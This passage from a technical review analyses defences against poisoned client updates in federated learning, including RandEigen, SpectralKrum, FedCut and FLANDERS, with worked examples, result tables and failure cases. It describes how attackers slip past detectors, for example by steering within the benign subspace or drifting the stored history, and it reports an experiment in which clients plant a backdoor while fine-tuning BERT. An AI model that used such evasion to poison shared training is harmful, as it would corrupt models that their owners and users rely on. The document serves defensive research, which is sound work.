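where *u*<sub>k</sub> is the update and *m*[*j*] is the median size of that coordinate across all clients. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) A coordinate of 0.3 where the median is 0.1 scores 0.3 + 2 = 2.3, while one of 1.2 where the median is 1 scores only 1.4. The audit thus concentrates on places where a client differs most from the rest. Clients also train differently, with an extra step and a correction term that make honest updates agree more closely.

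The changes in training matter more than the choice of coordinates. On CIFAR-100, with half of the clients sending random noise and the data divided very unevenly, accuracy was 39.4% with the full method, 35.6% when the audit used every coordinate, and 29.3% without the changes in training. On CIFAR-10 with the same kind of split, FL-OA reached 61.0% when 70% of the clients reversed the signs of half their coordinates, compared with 15.7% for plain averaging with the same local training.

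The root dataset in the CIFAR-10 test had 382 images, 79% of them from one class. FLTrust, presumably using the same images, still reached 74.0% accuracy when no client was malicious. Cao and colleagues had found FLTrust no better than guessing with a similar skew, but their root dataset had only about 20 images from the other nine classes, compared with about 80 here. The networks and the divisions of data also differed, but the comparison suggests that a skewed reference dataset can work if it has enough examples of the rarer classes.

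FL-OA changes who holds the reference data but keeps the same requirements for the data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested a root dataset with a skewed mix of classes, but they took it from the same set of training images as the clients' data, so they did not test unfamiliar images. They also assume that the law and concern for its reputation will make the second company audit honestly. A dishonest auditor could give its preferred clients all the weight.

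### Server data unlike the clients'

Mai and colleagues relax the requirement that is hardest to meet, a match with the clients' distribution. Their server uses its cursive characters or borrowed photographs both to filter updates and to train the global model a little, which they call server learning. The better of their filters, the loss filter, scores an update Δ by

$$-\langle \Delta, \nabla f_0 \rangle - \rho\,\lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

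where *f*<sub>0</sub> is the loss on the server's data and *ρ* is 0.1. The first term estimates how much the update would reduce that loss, and the second penalises length. If the gradient ∇*f*<sub>0</sub> is (−1, 0), the update (1, 0) scores 0.9 and its reverse scores −1.1. The update (10, 0) points the right way but scores 0 because it is so long.

Filtering and server learning work only when used together. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the server combines updates by geometric median, the clients' data are moderately uneven, and server learning has a low weight. Half the attackers are sign-flippers and half are label-flippers.

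| Added to the geometric median | EMNIST, 30% malicious | EMNIST, 60% malicious | CIFAR-10, 30% malicious | CIFAR-10, 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.0 | 4.1 | 66.1 | 9.0 |
| Loss filter | 71.4 | 2.2 | 56.6 | 9.9 |
| Server learning | 82.9 | 6.0 | 65.5 | 9.9 |
| Both | 84.6 | 74.7 | 69.9 | 52.9 |

The geometric median needs an honest majority, and the filter can create one. With 60% of clients malicious, a typical round of 20 has 12 attackers and eight honest clients. If the filter removes ten attackers, eight honest clients and two attackers remain. But the filter makes mistakes, and in some rounds the attackers still corrupt the result. Server learning then helps the model recover. With 30% of clients malicious, the median could work without the filter. Because the filter always discards half of the updates, its main effect in that case is to leave the median with fewer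 honest ones.

The server's data must still be free of poisoning and mostly correctly labeled. The 52.9% on CIFAR-10 is also far below the 73.8% that the geometric median reached without attackers, and neither kind of attacker in the experiments tried to look useful on the server's data.

### A reference selected from the clients' updates

A detector that needs no clean or labelled data may still need reference data from another source. *Anomaly Detection and Attack Mitigation in Federated Learning* (Huang, 2025), a thesis at York University in Toronto, proposes such a detector. It trains on updates that the clients send in the early rounds, when some of the clients may already be malicious.

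The server trains a variational autoencoder on all of these updates and keeps the half with the lowest reconstruction errors, which Huang calls pseudo-clean. It then trains a second autoencoder on that half alone. The target distribution for the second autoencoder's embeddings is a truncated Gaussian, a normal distribution cut off at −2.5 and 2.5 in each dimension, so that extreme updates cannot stretch the embedding space. In later rounds, the server rejects any update whose error exceeds the mean of the pseudo-clean errors by more than two standard deviations.

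Huang assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. The selection also works only if the first autoencoder, which was trained on both malicious and honest updates, reconstructs the malicious ones less accurately. Nearly identical updates from 30 colluding attackers might be easier to reconstruct than updates from 70 honest clients with different data, and would then enter the pseudo-clean half. Updates from honest clients with rare data are likely to be left out. The reference comes from the right population and the right kind of training, but it may be poisoned or biased.

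The threshold may also be too strict when nobody attacks. If honest errors are normally distributed, the lower half has a lower mean and a smaller spread than the whole, so about a third of honest clients would exceed the limit. Huang's results with attackers imply far fewer false alarms, but the thesis gives no detection results for rounds without attackers.

The experiments used MNIST, with two digits per client and 10% to 30% of clients malicious. When 30% of clients flipped signs, the detector had a precision of 0.92 (the share of flagged clients that were malicious) and a recall of 0.91 (the share of malicious clients it flagged). Global accuracy stabilised near 90%, compared with about 50% without a defence. A single autoencoder had a recall of 0.78, so the second stage seems to help.

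The comparison under additive noise is less reliable. With 10% of clients malicious, the thesis reports a precision of 0.899, a recall of 0.826 and an F1 score of 0.764 for the single autoencoder, but that precision and recall give an F1 score of 0.861. Both attacks were also simple ones that did not disguise malicious updates as honest, and picking the lowest errors is most likely to select honest clients against such attacks.

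## Detection that learns normal updates from the clients themselves

Huang's detector takes its reference from the clients once, in the early rounds. Other methods keep learning from the clients' updates throughout training. They need no public data or image generator, and they learn from the same population they monitor. But the server has to make assumptions about the clients, usually that most of them are honest.

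### Divide-and-conquer filtering

The divide-and-conquer filter of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr applies the main-direction test to the current round's updates alone. The server chooses *f*, the number of malicious clients it allows for, and then proceeds as follows:

1. It picks coordinates at random (10,000 in the experiments) and shortens every update to those coordinates.
2. It subtracts the mean *μ* of the shortened updates from each of them.
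3. It finds the direction *v* in which the results vary most. This is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has one centred update per row, and it matches the leading direction in PCA.
4. It gives each shortened update *u*<sub>i</sub> the score ⟨*u*<sub>i</sub> − *μ*, *v*⟩², its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
5. It removes the updates with the highest scores, usually *f* of them.
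6. It can repeat these steps on all the original updates with fresh coordinates. It then averages the updates that survived every pass.

Suppose five clients send updates with two coordinates, and the server assumes at most one client is malicious. The mean of the updates is (1, −0.78), and almost all the variation is in the second coordinate.

| Update | Update minus the mean | Score |
|---|---|---|
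| (1, 0) | (0, 0.78) | 0.61 |
| (1.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.88) | 0.78 |
| (0.8, −0.1) | (−0.2, 0.68) | 0.46 |
| (1, 0.1) | (0, 0.88) | 0.77 |
| (1, −4) | (0, −3.22) | 10.37 |

The server removes (1, −4) and averages the other four updates to get (1, 0.025). This is the right result if the fifth client is malicious. But the fifth client could be honest and have the only examples of some class, and learning that class could require the second weight to fall. Its update would still score 10.37, so the server would still remove it. The correct average would be (1, −0.78), and without the fifth client's update the model would learn nothing about the rare class.

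The server computes a new direction in every pass, so it can also sample new coordinates each time, which a trained autoencoder cannot easily do. This prevents an attacker from knowing which coordinates to avoid. However, each pass removes *f* updates even when nobody is attacking. If five passes each rejected a random ten of the same 50 honest clients, only about 16 would be accepted by all five. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used a single pass in their experiments.

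The filter can separate attackers from honest clients if their average updates are far enough apart. Let *ε* be the malicious share, and suppose that the variance within each group is at most *σ*² in every direction. If the two averages are at least *σ*√(6/*ε*) apart, some cut-off along the main direction leaves less than a share *ε* of each group on the wrong side. For 20% attackers, the required distance is about 5.5*σ*. Attackers who stay closer may escape the filter, but they would shift a plain average by less than 1.1*σ* in one round.

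Uneven data make *σ* larger, so attackers can move further from the honest average before the guarantee applies. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr saw this on FEMNIST, where the model reached 86.6% accuracy without an attack. One attack reduced accuracy to 7.3% when 20% of clients were malicious and could see the honest updates. Attackers who could not see those updates reduced it to 73.9% at worst, compared with 66.4% for Krum, the most robust of the older rules.

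### What robust mean estimation guarantees

Divide-and-conquer filtering borrows from robust mean estimation, the study of how to average data when an adversary has replaced some of them. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, write the guarantee as

$$\lVert \hat\mu - \mu_S \rVert \le \beta \sqrt{\lVert \Sigma_S \rVert_2}$$

Here *μ̂* is the server's estimate, *μ*<sub>S</sub> is the average honest update, and ‖Σ<sub>S</sub>‖<sub>2</sub> is the largest variance of the honest updates in any direction. For the trimmed mean and the geometric median, *β* grows with the square root of the number of weights, but for the best methods it does not depend on the number of weights.

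The guarantee holds only if the share of attackers is limited. Lee and colleagues' proof requires it to be below one in 12, although their method kept working in tests with up to about a third. The honest updates must also have a bounded spread, so that removing a modest share of them cannot move their average far. This condition does not protect rare data. If 2% of clients hold the only examples of some class, removing their updates may barely move the average, so the guarantee can still hold even though the model has lost all the updates trained on that class.

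The usual algorithm, iterative filtering, repeats the main-direction test until the largest variance in any direction falls below a threshold. Each time, the server removes updates with a probability that rises with their distance from the mean along the main direction, then finds the main direction of the remaining updates. This can remove attackers who push in different directions.

The server has to set that threshold from the variance of honest updates, so it needs clean data again. Lee and colleagues avoid this with RandEigen, which stops when the largest variance has almost stopped changing. RandEigen also uses random projection to shorten the updates before finding the main direction, which makes it fast enough for large networks. Computing such a filter separately on blocks of coordinates also saves time but weakens the guarantee in high dimensions.

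The proven bound for RandEigen's stopping rule is loose. It gives *β* = √20(2/*ε* + 2), which is about 116 when one client in 12 is malicious and about 900 when one in 100 is. Fewer attackers should make the problem easier, so the bound probably reflects the proof method more than the filter's behaviour.

Lee and colleagues had 20 clients fine-tune the language model BERT to classify sentences as positive or negative, while four of the clients tried to plant a backdoor. The backdoor worked every time with plain averaging, and RandEigen reduced its success rate to 6.6%. When there were no attackers, RandEigen lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

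Like most of these methods, RandEigen still needs an estimate of the share of attackers. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) show in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* that the worst-case error can be arbitrarily large if the server underestimates the number of attackers. For instance, if three attackers send enormous values, a trimmed mean that drops only the two highest and two lowest values keeps one of the enormous values.

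Allowing for too many attackers also has a price. If the server allows for *f̂* attackers among *n* clients and there are actually *f*, the worst-case ratio of squared error to honest variance is at least

$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}$$

With ten clients and no attackers, this ratio is 0.25 if the server allows for two attackers and 0.67 if it allows for four. The protection therefore has a drawback even in rounds without attackers.

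Random selection makes it harder to estimate the number of attackers in each round. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten per round, it will draw two attackers on average. But in about 32% of rounds it will draw three or more, which is too many for a server that allows for only two.

### Past rounds as the reference in SpectralKrum

Divide-and-conquer filtering takes its reference from a single round, whereas SpectralKrum, from Tripathi and colleagues, estimates the benign subspace from the aggregated updates of earlier rounds. These aggregates should be cleaner than raw client updates because the server has already filtered them.

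The server stores the last 50 aggregates. In each round, it excludes the longest 10% and the shortest 10% and applies PCA to the rest. It projects the clients' updates onto the resulting directions and runs a version of Krum on these low-dimensional embeddings to select the *n* − *f* − 2 updates with the closest neighbours. It then discards any selected update whose residual is above the 98th percentile of the stored aggregates' residuals. If none passes, it keeps the one with the smallest residual. The server averages the remaining updates, applies the average to the global model, and adds it to the stored aggregates.

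The residual threshold may be too strict because it is based on aggregates, and averaging several clients' updates cancels much of their individual variation. With ten clients and two expected attackers, Krum keeps six updates, and averaging them shrinks independent differences between clients to 1/√6, or 41%, of their original size. An honest client's residual could therefore easily exceed the threshold.

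The default settings are also inconsistent, because trimming leaves 40 aggregates, which cannot define the 50 directions that the server is supposed to keep. According to the written description, the server should then use the coordinate-wise median instead. SpectralKrum's results differ from the median's, so the code presumably keeps fewer directions.

Tripathi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, some of which held only a few classes. The server drew ten clients per round. The paper counts seven attack scenarios, but one of them is a run without an attack. Three of the other six need some explanation:

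- **Adaptive steering** puts most of the harmful change inside the benign subspace and shrinks the rest until it passes the residual threshold.
- **Buffer drift** adds a small, slowly growing push to honest updates in order to tilt the subspace over time.
- **Min-max** shifts the average honest update by a multiple of the honest updates' spread.

The table gives accuracy in per cent with two attackers per round, averaged over all training rounds. It includes four of the eight rival methods. The divide-and-conquer column shows the DnC-PMF variant.

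| Attack | SpectralKrum | Divide-and-conquer | MultiKrum | Geometric median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 51.6 | 51.7 | 57.8 | 55.2 |
| Sign-flipping | 49.7 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 52.1 | 49.1 |
| Adaptive steering | 49.7 | 51.1 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 45.2 |
| Buffer drift | 47.5 | 49.8 | 47.5 | 54.7 | 53.2 |
| Label-flipping | 39.0 | 50.5 | 50.4 | 57.1 | 55.8 |
| Min-max | 48.7 | 50.9 | 50.8 | 56.4 | 51.8 |
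| Backdoor | 47.2 | 51.2 | 50.7 | 57.5 | 55.5 |

Tripathi and colleagues conclude that SpectralKrum helps against attacks that leave the benign subspace, but has no consistent advantage against label-flipping and min-max attacks, which stay inside it. The second half of this conclusion is well supported, since SpectralKrum was 18 percentage points behind the geometric median under label-flipping.

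The first half is weaker. SpectralKrum beat the geometric median by ten points under adaptive steering, but the divide-and-conquer variant, which uses no history, did better in every row of the results table. SpectralKrum trails that variant by 1.4 points under adaptive steering and 2.3 points under buffer drift, although Tripathi and colleagues write that it matches or exceeds the variant in both cases.

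MultiKrum is the most informative comparison because it also selects updates by their neighbours and averages them, but uses neither a subspace nor a residual threshold. It tied with SpectralKrum under buffer drift and did better in every other test. The subspace learned from past rounds therefore added nothing measurable in these tests. It also took time, with SpectralKrum needing 1.3 seconds per round, compared with 0.17 for the divide-and-conquer variant and less than 0.01 for MultiKrum.

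SpectralKrum was also more accurate under five of the six attacks than with no attack. Attacks rarely improve a model, so the figures may vary by several points from run to run, and small gaps between methods mean little. A threshold that rejects too many honest clients could also explain the poor result without an attack. The backdoor row reports only overall accuracy, not how often the backdoor worked.

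### Grouping clients by similarity

A server can also compare clients' updates directly with one another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) chose this approach in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Spatial-temporal Analysis of Local Model Updates* because they doubted that a server could obtain data like the clients' to train an autoencoder. Their server computes the cosine similarity between every pair of updates and merges the most similar ones until two groups remain. If the groups are different enough, it keeps only the larger. Otherwise it keeps all the updates, so it need not exclude honest clients in a round without an attack.

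The server then takes the coordinate-wise median of the accepted updates, *u*, and compares it with a running average of earlier rounds:

$$v \leftarrow \beta v + (1-\beta)\,u$$

If *u* and *v* point more than 90 degrees apart, the server skips the round. Otherwise it moves the model along *v*, taking a smaller step the farther apart they point. This check can stop a round in which the server happens to draw mostly attackers. The server does not need to know which client sent which update, so the check suits systems that hide clients' identities.

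Two groups are too few if the attackers split into several groups. FedCut, from Gu and colleagues, chooses the number of groups by finding the largest gap between consecutive eigenvalues of its similarity graph. The graph includes updates from several rounds, so clients that collude repeatedly become easier to spot.

FedCut also uses the number of groups to recognise attackers who hide among honest updates. Suppose 30 attackers send nearly identical updates that lie well within the range of 70 honest ones. On a scale fine enough to show how similar the attackers' updates are, the honest updates look unrelated to one another, so the graph has 71 groups, one for the attackers and one for each honest client. Gu and colleagues prove that this kind of attack produces more than half as many groups as there are clients, whereas attackers whose updates lie far from the honest ones produce fewer than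 half.

The proof requires honest clients to outnumber attackers and every honest update to lie within a fixed distance of the honest average. That distance grows when clients' data differ. In the experiments, FedCut's average accuracy across attacks was 2.1% to 16.5% better than rival defences'. Its worst-case accuracy, which matters more in practice because the attacker chooses the attack, was 17.6% to 69.5% better.

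### Forecasting each client's next update

FLANDERS, from Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, compares each client with its own past. The server arranges the weights that clients return in round *t* into a matrix Θ<sub>t</sub>, with one column per client, and forecasts it from the previous round:

$$\hat\Theta_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B$$

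Matrix *A* describes how the weights influence one another, and *B* does the same for the clients. The server fits both to recent rounds by least squares. A client's anomaly score is the distance between the weights forecast for it and the weights it returns, and the server keeps the *k* clients with the lowest scores. Before refitting *A* and *B*, the server replaces the columns of rejected clients with earlier weights or with the global model.

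This works only if honest clients are more predictable than malicious ones. Gabrielli and colleagues tested this by following one honest and one malicious client on MNIST for 50 rounds. Under each of four attacks, the honest client's successive models had more information in common than the malicious client's. All four attacks alter the update directly. A client that trains steadily on flipped labels might be just as predictable as an honest one, but FLANDERS is not designed for such clients.

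The forecast also covers only clients that took part in the previous round. If the server draws ten of 100 clients at random, on average only one of them was in the round before. The server scores the other nine by how far their weights lie from the global model. This distance is the length of the change they made, so the score misses a client that only reverses the direction of its change. FLANDERS therefore works much better for a few hospitals or banks that join every round than for millions of phones.

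*A* is also too large to use for the whole model, because it has one row and one column for each weight. For the 1.66-million-weight digit network, it would have 2.8 trillion entries. A server would have to forecast a small selection of weights instead, which carries the same risk as any other surrogate vector of missing a concentrated change.

### A malicious majority

Without a trusted dataset, most of these methods treat the majority of updates as normal. Suppose four of ten clients honestly change a weight by +1 and six colluding attackers change it by −1. The mean is −0.2, so the honest updates are 1.2 away from it and the malicious ones are 0.8 away. Divide-and-conquer filtering therefore gives the honest clients higher anomaly scores, and if it removes four updates, only attackers remain. The clustering method of Li, Liu and colleagues also keeps the attackers because they are the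 larger group. FedCut's proof no longer applies in this case.

SpectralKrum fails in a similar way. If seven of ten clients send the same malicious update, each of them has six neighbours at distance zero, so Krum selects only their updates. The residual threshold may flag them all, but the server then keeps the update with the smallest residual, which is still malicious. A defence with a good root dataset can withstand a malicious majority because its reference does not come from the clients.

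Malicious clients can outnumber honest ones in a given round even when most clients overall are honest. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random each round, attackers outnumber honest clients in about 4% of rounds. Over 100 rounds, this will almost certainly happen at least once.

FLANDERS is meant to withstand rounds in which most clients are malicious, and in principle it can, because it compares clients with forecasts rather than with one another. If ten hospitals behave honestly for 20 rounds and an attacker then takes over seven of them, the forecasts still describe honest behaviour, so all seven may stand out. But the server can exclude all seven only if *k*, the number of clients it keeps, is at most three. If *k* is five, it accepts at least two attackers however high their scores are.

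FLANDERS also has no forecast in the first round, so Gabrielli and colleagues recommend using a robust rule such as Krum or the trimmed mean for that round. Those rules require an honest majority, and FLANDERS therefore still relies on that assumption, though mainly at the start.

### A poisoned history

Methods that rely on past rounds can fail if attackers were present from the beginning. Gabrielli and colleagues describe a case for FLANDERS in which a client sends poisoned weights in the first round, the server averages them into the global model, and the client sends poisoned weights again in the second round. The client's behaviour now matches the record of past rounds, so its anomaly score may be low enough to avoid detection.

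The running average used by Li, Liu and colleagues can recover from a bad start, but slowly. Suppose attackers have driven it to −1 for some weight, all later updates are +1, and *β* is 0.9. After *t* honest rounds the average is 1 − 2 × 0.9<sup>*t*</sup>, which first becomes positive in the seventh round, so the server skips the first six. The same arithmetic applies to an attack on a clean history, so a malicious majority achieves nothing in one round but starts to control the model if it lasts seven.

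Attackers can also manipulate SpectralKrum's stored aggregates gradually. A push that grows over time can add a new direction to the subspace, but a constant push cannot, because PCA subtracts the aggregates' mean. If the push rises steadily from 0 to 0.3 in the aggregates over 50 rounds, its standard deviation is about 0.09. Once that exceeds the standard deviation along the weakest direction the server keeps, the attackers' direction can enter the subspace, and the residual then no longer includes changes along that direction.

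The buffer-drift attack tries to do this, but it did not visibly lower SpectralKrum's accuracy. This is somewhat reassuring, although the test had only two attackers among ten clients. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who track the subspace as it changes might do more damage.

The FedCVAE detector scores updates by the reconstruction error of a conditional variational autoencoder. Published accounts conflict on whether the server trains the autoencoder in advance. If so, FedCVAE needs reference updates, as the 2020 detector does. If the autoencoder instead learns from clients during federated training, it is as exposed to early attackers as the 2019 detector.

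Divide-and-conquer filtering keeps no history, so attackers cannot corrupt its reference in advance. But it also cannot detect a client that pushes the model slightly in the same direction for hundreds of rounds. To catch such a client, a server has to recognise it when it returns, as FLANDERS does, and this may not be possible in systems that keep users anonymous.

### When honest clients form several groups

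These methods also assume that honest clients resemble one another, so even an honest majority with a clean history may not be enough. Suppose 64 of 100 clients are honest, but half of them are children's hospitals and half treat only adults, so their updates form two groups of 32. If the 36 attackers send similar updates, they form the largest group, and a server that trusts the largest group would accept their updates.

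The server could accept several groups, but it would need a way to tell a second honest group from a group of attackers. Similarity is not enough, because the members of either group resemble each other and differ from the rest. A few trusted records from a children's hospital could let the server distinguish the two.
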